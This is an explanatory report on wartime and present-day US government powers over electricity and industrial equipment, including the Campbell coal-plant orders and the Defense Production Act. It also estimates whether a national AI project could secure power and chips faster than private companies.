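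Critics repeatedly objected that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the early 1970s, long public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted its safety rules. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons production to a separate agency. That agency, and later the Energy Department, ran Hanford and the other weapons plants and still judged their safety. The plants did not get a permanent outside safety board until 1988, and that board could only make recommendations.

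### Did oversight cost time?

Groves later testified that Stimson had told him to save even a single day if he could. By that standard, almost any check looks too slow. The evidence is more mixed in the cases where someone did apply a check.

| Check | Cost in time | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on AAA ratings within 24 hours | None apparent | A record, but no refusal in advance |
| Juries setting land prices | None for construction, because the Army already had possession | Higher payments |
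| House hearings on Oak Ridge land, 1943 | Two days of hearings | Ten recommendations |
| Engel's demands, 1945 | Some of senior officials' time | A visit to Oak Ridge |
| Feynman's safety briefing at Y-12 | None noticeable | Staff who could recognize a dangerous build-up of uranium |
| Longer cooling of Hanford's fuel | 25 days for each batch | About a ninth of the iodine |
| First congressional vote on Kingston, 1950–51 | 36 days | Public approval of the plant's first funds |
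| Senate inquiry into Dixon–Yates | None for the uranium plants | A conflict of interest exposed |

A check delays a project only if it holds up a step that everything else is waiting for. Y-12's power supply was ready well before its racetracks, so a week's argument over a power line would probably not have delayed the bomb, whereas a week's delay to the magnet coils might have. The government could take land and settle the price years later because the law separated possession from payment. Even so, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the Hanford site, settled claims there out of court because time mattered more to the project than money, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

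Cooling Hanford's fuel for longer meant an unavoidable delay. Getting Congress's consent for Kingston also took time, but far less than building the plant did.

The strongest case for secrecy is what might have happened if Truman's committee had held hearings on Hanford in June 1943. Farm-state members might have joined Roosevelt in asking for another site, and a second search would have delayed the project by months. Germany might also have learned something useful from the publicity. Those risks justify closed hearings, but they are a weaker reason for holding none, because Truman's questions were about land prices, which the House was able to investigate at Oak Ridge two months later.

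Some problems that the missing checks might have caught came to light only by accident or decades later. Segrè found the dangerous uranium at Y-12 because Los Alamos happened to send him there. Families near Hanford did not learn about the iodine until the children who had drunk the milk in 1945 were in their forties.

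## What powers over electricity and equipment does the US government have now?

Most of the government's wartime powers over industry survive in two laws. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power stations to run, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president put priority ratings on orders to manufacturers. Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used Section 202(c) far more often than in the previous 25 years, and in September 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority.

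### The emergency clause for electricity

The main wording of Section 202(c) has not changed since 1935. In wartime, the secretary needs no further justification for an order. In peacetime, the secretary must determine that an emergency exists, but the qualifying causes are broad: a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". According to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*, the secretary can issue an order without an application.

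In 2015 Congress added rules for orders that make a plant break environmental limits. Such an order overrides federal, state and local limits for up to 90 days, but the plant can exceed them only during the hours when the emergency requires it. The secretary can renew the order for another 90 days as often as he finds it necessary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that renewals could in principle go on indefinitely. The department's own 1981 regulations are meant for short emergencies, and utilities are expected to solve long-term problems themselves.

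For a long time the department kept to that. The Congressional Research Service lists 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, of which 23 were storms, heatwaves or other bad weather. Only 16 of the 39 events occurred in the 25 years to the end of 2024, and the rest occurred in the next 21 months.

### Power plants that were due to close

Before May 2025, the department had issued these orders only when a utility, a state or a regional grid operator (which balances supply and demand across a region) asked for one, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review. On 23 May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, acting on his own initiative, ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open. Its owner, Consumers Energy, was going to close it eight days later. The company had spent years arranging the closure and hundreds of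 millions of dollars on replacement power, and state regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan. After the order, the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

Wright did the same for other plants. POWER (2026) counts 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and 2 April 2026. Twenty dealt with a winter storm in January, and 16 kept six ageing plants open in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Those six could generate about 4.4 GW, nearly twice the TVA's total capacity in August 1945. Coal plants accounted for about 3.7 GW of that, and a plant that burns gas or oil accounted for the rest. In June the department also ordered a coal plant in Florida to stay open.

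An order to keep a plant open does not ensure that the plant can run. When Wright ordered Unit 1 of Colorado's Craig station to stay open on 30 December 2025, the unit had already been out of service for 11 days because of a valve failure, and it was not available again until 20 January. Two of its owners asked the department to reconsider, arguing that the unit was a poor way to get dependable power.

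The department bases its case mainly on growing demand, much of it from AI. Its July 2025 study projected that US demand would rise by 101 GW by 2030, with data centres accounting for 50 GW of the increase. The study estimated that if plants retired on schedule, hours of insufficient supply would rise from 8.1 a year to 817. According to the study, grid operators would not let this happen, and the 817-hour figure is a measure of how much new demand the system could not serve.

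The local evidence supports the department more than its critics acknowledge. MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025, and a survey projected that its region would be short by 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW in 2030. The Campbell plant's 1.56 GW would cover the 2027 shortfall. But the environmental groups that oppose the orders say there is no evidence that the plant has ever prevented an outage.

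### The Campbell ruling

Three states and a group of environmental organizations sued over the first Campbell order, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set it aside on 11 September 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity. The risk must also call for immediate action by the department in particular, because states and utilities cannot or will not deal with it.

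Pillard relied partly on the order of the clauses in the law. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily, and 202(b) allows compulsion when a state or utility asks for it. Section 202(c) comes after both, which suggested to her that Congress meant it as a last resort. She also pointed out that states have decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close. On the department's reading, it could order any plants it preferred, in any state, to run. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes a passage warning that this "invites frequent federal interventions".

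The ruling did not close the plant, because the court took nearly 16 months to decide on a 90-day order and by then the sixth order was in force. On 13 November Wright issued a seventh, which runs until 12 February 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). The department asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had narrowed the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court denied the request in early December (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026). The Supreme Court could still take the case.

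If the ruling stands, a general forecast that AI will need more electricity does not count as an emergency, even if it is accurate. In a war, the secretary would not have to show an emergency.

Congress could settle the question. One Senate bill would let the department delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and nothing else would meet the emergency. A House bill would limit orders to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months.

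### Who pays for the orders

Electricity customers, not the Treasury, pay the cost of these orders. In August 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, approved rules for sharing the Campbell plant's costs. Consumers Energy joined the court case mainly to protect its right to recover those costs. Danis (2026), in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, argues that people across the Midwest will pay even if courts overturn the orders.

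The amount is disputed. At a hearing in May 2026 the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million so far, according to Inside Climate News, while Danis gives a figure of up to $180 million by March. In November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Part of the difference is presumably revenue from the plant's electricity sales, which would reduce the net cost but not the spending. The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, estimates that the orders for plants in six states have cost customers more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell, according to Daly (2026), *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*.

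This way of paying removes a check that the wartime programmes had. Congress voted on each expansion of the TVA's Kingston plant, but it does not have to approve money for Campbell. An energy secretary can therefore commit hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people who pay can object only through a regulator or a court.

### Data centres on backup power

Wright has also applied Section 202(c) to the largest users of electricity. In a letter of 22 January 2026, he offered grid operators orders that would let them call on customers' backup generators. He would issue an order only if the grid's own power stations were not enough, and only for generators at non-critical sites. The Texas operator, ERCOT, got the first order two days later, as Winter Storm Fern approached. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and Duke Energy in the Carolinas got theirs on 26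 January. These orders covered data centres' generators during the highest level of grid emergency, when an operator is cutting off customers or is about to do so.

If a data centre drawing 100 MW from the grid switches to its own diesel generators, that 100 MW becomes available to other customers. Air-pollution permits normally restrict how long such generators can run. An emergency order can lift that restriction, but the fuel on site often lasts only a day or two.

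Operators repeatedly asked for these orders. Seven got one during the winter, and the department issued seven more in the summer, but it is unclear how much the generators ran. In October the department issued an order for the mid-Atlantic ahead of expected strain on the system (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). Combs reported that month that an order authorized the operator to direct "large-load customers" to backup power if necessary (*Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

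Section 202(c) mentions generating and delivering electricity but not limiting its use, so orders under it apply to data centres mainly as owners of generators. States can regulate consumption more directly. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in a grid emergency.

### The Defense Production Act

The 1950 act keeps a simpler version of the wartime rating system, with only two grades, DO and the higher DX. A manufacturer must pass either rating on to its own suppliers, and a company that breaks another contract to comply is not liable for damages. Priority inflation like that of the 1940s is still possible with two grades, and it would be likely if every AI-related purchase received a DX rating, as the U.S.-China commission proposed.

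The rating must serve "national defense", which the act defines broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A separate clause covers scarce equipment needed to expand the country's energy supply, if the expansion could not reasonably happen without priority. In January 2001 the government used the act to make gas companies keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. A president could probably make a similar argument for rating transformers or turbines for AI data centres. Trump's February order on coal, *Strengthening United States National Defense With America's Beautiful Clean Coal Power Generation* (Federal Register, 2026), already calls the grid the foundation of national defence.

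Allocation is also still possible, but it needs more justification. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without significantly disrupting that market. That finding might not be hard to make for the most advanced AI chips. The government would then need staff to track where the chips were and how each owner was using them. The War Production Board had thousands of people doing this for steel and copper, but no agency does it for chips today.

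The act's third power is financial. The president can make loans, guarantee them, buy goods or promise to buy them later, so that companies build capacity the market would not support. Union Oil's shale plant got its price guarantee this way. In June 2022 President Biden made grid transformers eligible for this kind of support. In October 2026, when an infrastructure grant from the Biden years was running out, the Energy Department turned to the act's funds for the grid (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). Congress has to provide the money, which limits how much support the president can offer.

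Most of the act is temporary. Its last long renewal, which Congress passed in 2018, ran until 30 September 2025, and its main powers have since depended on further votes. A project that relied on ratings for several years would need Congress to keep renewing those powers.

### The act and AI developers

Two administrations have invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) in dealing with AI companies. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

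In the second case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in February 2026 that he might invoke the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wanted the company to lift its ban on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, he moved to label it a supply-chain risk instead, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

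The act probably would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a rated order for something it does not supply. An order for access to an existing model, on the terms other customers get, would have a good chance in court. An order to retrain the model without its restrictions looks more like a demand for a new product. The threat still gave Hegseth some leverage, because the government could rewrite the rules and no court has decided how far the act itself reaches.

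### Foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), lets the energy secretary block equipment purchases that involve a "covered foreign entity" and pose an undue risk. The term covers any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The secretary can also order owners to disconnect or replace existing equipment, after considering whether secure replacements are available. He has until 24 December to publish any rules needed to carry out the order.

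The list of equipment covers much of what a data centre needs besides chips, including transformers, batteries, turbines and backup generators. It also covers the uninterruptible power supplies that keep critical infrastructure running during a power cut. The order cites AI and data centres as reasons the country now depends more on reliable electricity, but it does not increase the supply of equipment. It may even reduce supply in the short run, because buyers who lose a Chinese supplier have to join another supplier's queue. The secretary can limit the shortfall by licensing purchases or publishing a list of approved vendors.

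The bulk-power order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this law does not authorize tariffs. The order is probably more likely to survive a legal challenge than the tariffs were, because presidents have traditionally used the law to block transactions in foreign property.

### Federal land and loans

The government has supported AI's power supply mostly with land and credit, without compelling anyone. Its largest project is at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment site in Ohio. The Energy Department is working there with the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generating capacity, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. The department expects the site to become the world's largest data centre and power complex. The two power stations that private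 utilities built to supply the enrichment plant had a combined capacity of about 2.4 GW, less than a quarter of the new capacity planned.

Portsmouth is one of several sites the department plans to use for AI. In July 2025 it picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Paducah, for AI data centres and power plants. The government already owns the land, so it does not have to take it from anyone, as the Army did at Oak Ridge in 1942. But its role is much smaller than in the 1950s, when it owned the Portsmouth plant, bought all the power under a 25-year contract and set the schedule. Private partners are now providing much of the Portsmouth project, and they can slow it down if demand for AI is lower than they expect.

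The department also makes large loans. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which it says will add more than 16 GW. It lent $1.52 billion to restart the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan and $1 billion for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania. The administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is meant to protect other customers. Under it, technology companies promise to build, bring or buy their own power supplies and pay for the grid upgrades they need.

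### Seizure and compensation

A president who went further and took over power stations or data centres would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike. Truman argued that the army could not do without steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and came from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

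Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, weaker when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. A seizure of AI companies would fall in the weakest category if Congress had rejected the idea, and in the strongest if Congress had passed a law authorizing it.

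Some laws do allow seizure. The DPA included a general power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A descendant of the 1916 law behind the Niagara requisition still lets the president place compulsory orders and take over plants that refuse them, in wartime or when war is imminent. A 1948 law does not require a war, and applies to goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces or the atomic weapons programme. No court has decided whether a trained model counts as such a good.

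Anyone whose property the government takes can claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses at a coal mine it had seized and run during the war. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the owners of gold mines received no compensation for a War Production Board order that shut them down, because the government had not taken the mines for its own use. Under these precedents, a company would have a strong claim if the government took over its data centre, but a weak one if it had to leave the grid for a few hours. The company's customers would probably have the weakest claims, since the Niagara ruling gave little protection to people who had only a contract.

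### Which wartime instruments remain

| Wartime instrument | Present law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Defense Production Act | A defence or energy purpose, and periodic renewal by Congress |
| Allocation of scarce goods | Defense Production Act | Findings of scarcity, and staff to run it |
| Orders to run or connect power plants | Section 202(c) | A real emergency, as the D.C. Circuit now reads it |
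| Preference for one customer, as at Hanford | Possibly Section 202(c), which covers "delivery" | Untested for this purpose |
| Requisition | The 1916 law's descendant, and the 1948 law | War or military orders, with compensation |
| State construction | Spending laws, loans and federal land | Money from Congress |

A mild version of a government-led project would therefore need little new legislation. Officials could already give its orders priority ratings, put it on federal land and lend to the utilities that supply it. Compulsory pooling of private compute would go well beyond recent uses of the Defense Production Act, and nationalization in peacetime would need an act of Congress. In 1918 the War Industries Board wanted Congress to let the president centralize control of the country's electricity and develop new power sources. Congress did not pass the bill, even though the country was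 at war.

Officials have so far used these powers in ways that favour AI data centres in shortages lasting years but disadvantage them in shortages lasting hours. The Campbell orders keep capacity available for growing demand and spread the cost across millions of customers, many of whom will never use the new data centres. When the grid is close to failing, the backup orders move data centres onto their own generators first so that homes keep their power. In 1944, by contrast, the War Production Board put Hanford ahead of every other customer.

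That ranking depends more on which facilities are classified as critical than on any law. Wright's letter exempted critical facilities, and no statute stops an energy secretary from classifying a government AI project as one. The project would then keep its grid connection while ordinary data centres switched to diesel generators. If that did not free enough power, households would lose theirs next.

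## Could a government project power AI faster than private companies do?

Within a year or two, a government could probably give one AI project more chips and electricity than any company has, mainly by taking them from other users. Raising the total supply would take longer, and private companies are already trying to do that with more money than the Manhattan or Apollo programmes had.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Berg and Ho, published in July 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing. They calculated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (individual additions or multiplications) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the size of the largest run at the time of publication, and about 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They estimated what was physically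 possible and did not predict that a project would happen.

### From dollars to operations

Their first calculation starts with money:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, which matches the Apollo programme's peak share of the economy. About 80 per cent of it, or $195 billion a year, buys hardware.
2. In 2025 each dollar of H100 hardware could perform about 22 billion operations a second. Berg and Ho assume that this improves by 30 per cent a year, so three years of spending buy 3.99 times as much computing as the first year's alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). The total is about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
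3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. They achieve 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, because they spend much of the time waiting for data.
5. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. It is proportional to the spending, so the Manhattan Project's peak share, which was half as large, would give 6 × 10²⁸.

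The second calculation assumes no extra spending. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and, by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, projected that another $230 billion of hardware would be added each year on average. Together these would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that this hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, though the same 40 per cent and 8-bit assumptions give about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure.

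In this version, the project gains by putting the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway under one owner.

### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho think the project would bring AI training forward by about two years. The largest run they knew of, for xAI's Grok 3 model, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025. On Epoch's trend, the largest runs grow fourfold each year and would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027. The national run would be ten times larger, a size the trend would reach about 20 months later.

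Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips under one organization would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which is roughly a year of growth at the trend rate. This gain would come only once, because there would be no more rivals' chips to add. Growth would then depend on new chips and new power, as it does now.

The remaining months are more doubtful. To get them, the project would have to build its power supply faster than companies do and put nearly all its chips into a single run for 100 days. Companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so most of that work would stop. Berg and Ho acknowledge that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a large one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected, though it was a far smaller step than a factor of 500. Y-12's racetracks,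 built without a pilot plant, were four months late.

### Testing the 7.4 GW

Berg and Ho's power figure depends heavily on their assumption of 40 per cent utilization. At nearly 1.3 kilowatts each, 27 million H100s would need 34 GW, or 38 GW with overheads. Assuming that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient every year lowers the total to about 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho then multiply by 40 per cent, the same utilization they used for computing speed, to get 7.4 GW.

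That last step probably lowers the estimate too much. A chip that performs 40 per cent of its theoretical arithmetic draws more than 40 per cent of its maximum power, because its memory and network links keep working while the arithmetic units wait. The true average must lie between 7.4 and 18.5 GW, and is likely nearer the top.

The supply also has to cover peaks in demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth those swings, but they cannot supply a higher load for days.

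An independent forecast supports the higher figure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the power needed per H100-equivalent, including overheads, will fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 700 watts in 2026 and 550 watts in 2027. At those rates, 27 million chips would need 15 to 19 GW. It also projects 100 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide by the end of 2027, so 27 million does not look excessive.

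American power stations generated roughly 4,400 TWh in 2025, an average of about 500 GW. As a share of the country's electricity, the AI project falls between the two atomic programmes.

| Load | Average power | Share of US generation |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 0.27 GW | 0.9 per cent |
| AI project at 40 per cent of full power | 7.4 GW | 1.5 per cent |
| AI project near full power | 18.5 GW | 3.7 per cent |
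| AEC, 1957 (Rhodes's figure) | About 5 GW | 6.7 per cent |

The country could therefore supply either version, in principle. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* puts growth in US demand at nearly 2 per cent, or about 10 GW of average load, a year. The smaller version would use about nine months of that growth, and the larger one not quite two years of it.

Concentrating the power in one place is harder. At 18.5 GW, a single campus would draw much more than New York City does at its peak. Berg and Ho deliberately assumed a single site as the worst case for power. A project that linked chips at many existing data centres could use the supply already there, but its engineers would have to train one model over long-distance connections.

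Forecasts of this kind have wide margins of error. Berg and Ho estimate that a data centre of the size expected around 2028 could train a model ten times larger than Leopold Aschenbrenner had estimated a year earlier. Aschenbrenner calls his own numbers "very rough" in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*.

### Could the state redirect planned gas plants?

Berg and Ho suggest powering the project with gas-fired plants totalling 8.8 GW that developers planned to finish in 2027. That would cover a 7.4 GW project with little to spare, but less than half of an 18.5 GW one. Because plants break down and need maintenance, the IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas generators must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. With that margin, even the smaller project would need 9.6 to 12.6 GW, and the larger one 24 to 31 GW.

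It is also unclear how much redirecting the plants would add. Berg and Ho say that much of this power was meant for data centres anyway, so the national project would take it from other AI developers. Any other redirected power would come from other customers, in regions where the Energy Department is already keeping old coal plants open to avoid shortages. Most plants due in 2027 are already under construction. The government could still claim their output if the campus were nearby or the transmission lines had enough capacity, but it would be too late to move most of the turbines.

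Berg and Ho also suggest enlarging a big campus already under way and taking the missing power from plants nearby. They assumed that developers had planned 3.4 GW at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 GW at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Raising either to 7.4 GW would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's, which they thought local people would barely notice. By the same calculation, raising either to 18.5 GW would take about 10 per cent of Texas's capacity or 29 per cent of Pennsylvania's, which people would certainly notice. They also assume that the government could requisition power plants under the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows it.

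Money would not be the obstacle. The generating plant would cost an estimated $8 billion or so, and even three times that would be a small part of a budget of $244 billion a year.

Berg and Ho's best precedent for speed is Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built three 4.8 GW gas-fired plants in about two and a half years, finishing in 2018. A determined state customer can get gas plants built quickly. But turbine makers were short of orders at the time, so Egypt did not have to wait for turbines.

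### Private spending has overtaken the estimate

When Berg and Ho wrote, an Apollo-sized budget for AI still sounded like something only a government would attempt. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was likely to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. That would be about 2.3 per cent of US national income, nearly three times Apollo's peak share and almost six times the Manhattan Project's. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI in the US, since they build all over the world and not everything they buy is for AI. But even half of the total would exceed Apollo's share.

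Other estimates support this. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* cites a Bank of America forecast of $1 trillion in data centre spending in 2026. The IEA's more cautious annual outlook, published in November 2026, puts global investment at $565 billion in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report.

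Companies have also built quickly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive. The company saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers, much as the Army took over other buyers' half-built machines for K-25. Larger sites take longer. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene will cost $32 billion and take around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is a little faster than the TVA built its Shawnee power plant in the 1950s, though Abilene's builders were not also constructing a power station of Shawnee's size.

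The IEA now tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts their projected capacity at around 50 GW, about equal to Great Britain's peak demand. The average site would therefore draw about 540 MW, and a national project that needed 18.5 GW could pool about 34 average sites without building a power station. It would need the owners' consent or a law that made consent unnecessary.

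The companies' growth is slowing in places. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about double the 485 TWh of 2025, while Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives roughly 1,000 TWh from the November outlook. Investment is booming, but the agency says bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely. It sees more room for surprise after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded. The companies would already have removed these bottlenecks if money could do so quickly.

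### The queue for turbines and transformers

Gas turbines are the clearest example. Orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. By July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its German rival Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the IEA's findings, puts the waits at about five years for turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for the high-end memory that AI chips need.

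A government with priority ratings could move to the front of the queue for turbines. At 18.5 GW, with the IEA's allowance for spare machines, the project would need 24 to 31 GW of turbines. GE Vernova planned to reach about 20 GW of output a year in 2026, so the order would use more than a year of its production. Everyone behind it, including utilities replacing old plants, would wait at least a year longer. Installing the turbines takes about two years for a large plant, so a rated order placed today would produce little electricity before 2028 or 2029. An ordinary buyer would have to wait even longer for any.

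Companies are trying to avoid the grid by generating their own power. *The IEA Weighs in* reports proposals for 70 GW of generators at data centres, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA doubts that generating power on site will be faster for most of these projects, because they need the same scarce turbines.

Manufacturers are expanding cautiously. The three largest turbine makers (the third is Japan's Mitsubishi Power) are all increasing production, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, according to Patel (2026), *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that most of the growth will come from existing factories, because the makers do not want to be left with empty new ones if demand falls. Turbine orders collapsed in the early 2000s when a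 boom in American gas plants ended, and the makers are wary of a repeat.

### How conditions differ from the 1940s

The power system that supplied Oak Ridge was already growing by three times as much as the site would ever need. Today's American grid has much less spare capacity when demand peaks, but it has plenty at other times, since the country's power stations could produce well over twice the average load. A training run can save its progress and stop, so an AI campus could agree to shut down during the few hundred hours of the year when supply is tightest. It would lose perhaps 3 or 4 per cent of its computing time, and the rest of the year it could use generating capacity that would otherwise be idle. The IEA recommends offering faster grid connections to data centres that accept such terms. This seems to me the most promising way to find several gigawatts soon, and companies can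 use it without a national project.

The Army was also the only buyer of enrichment equipment. No private company was separating uranium in 1942, so the Manhattan Project competed for resources with shell factories and shipyards but had no domestic rival with the same aim. A national AI project would have many. It would have to absorb the companies, along with their staff and customer contracts, or compete with them for the same turbines and chips. Merging them could easily use up some of the year that pooling is supposed to save.

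Most of the Manhattan Project's suppliers were American factories subject to the War Production Board's directives. Today the United States imports most of its large transformers, and two of the three big turbine makers are foreign. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. An American priority rating has no force in either country. Berg and Ho themselves warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for launching a national project, would also cut off much of its hardware.

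A project of this size could not stay hidden either. The Bonneville Power Administration supplied Hanford's "mystery load" without the public knowing its purpose. Commercial satellites can now see a large AI campus as soon as workers clear the land, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power it will draw. A rival state could follow construction and plan an attack. The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

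### China: ample power and scarce chips

China is a useful test because the state already directs much of its AI infrastructure and electricity is not its main problem. China generated more than 10,000 TWh in 2024, over twice the American total. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts China's 2026 demand growth at 5.5 per cent, against close to 2 per cent in the United States. China's growth amounts to about 65 GW of extra average load in one year. At that pace, it adds as much load in about three and a half months as the larger version of the American project would need.

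Beijing has steered some of this power towards computing. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which began in 2022, named eight national hubs and encouraged companies to build data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap. But the surplus came from decades of building power stations and long transmission lines for China's factories and cities, not for AI. AI developers benefited much as Oak Ridge benefited from dams built for aluminium.

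Governments have a harder time expanding chip supply than power supply. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into its chip industry without closing the gap. Using more electricity can make up for part of the gap. In 2025 Huawei linked 384 of its Ascend chips into a system with about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's comparable rack of 72 chips, but it drew nearly four times the electricity. China can supply the extra electricity, but it still needs factories to make five times as many chips.

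State direction also led to some waste. Chinese press reports in early 2025 described many new data centres as largely idle because local governments had built them without securing good chips or customers. China's chip shortage suggests that a government that can order power stations at will may still be unable to obtain chips, the scarcest part. The shortage is partly the result of foreign controls, though, so it does not prove that states are bad at obtaining chips.

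### What a state could shorten and what it could only reassign

A government can shorten delays caused by rules, procedures and divided ownership without taking anything from another buyer. When delays come from a fixed output of machines or a limited number of trained people, in the short run it can only choose which buyers get them.

| Bottleneck | Typical wait in 2026 | What a government could do |
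|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years | Shorten: provide federal sites and faster reviews |
| Grid connection | Often years | Shorten in part: connect users that can pause, drop speculative applications |
| Chips divided among rivals | None, once companies own them | Shorten: pool them, for a single gain of about a year |
| Gas turbines | 3 to 5 years | Reassign |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Reassign those made in the United States |
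| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | Reassign only with the agreement of foreign suppliers |
| Skilled labour | Varies by region | Reassign, or train over several years |

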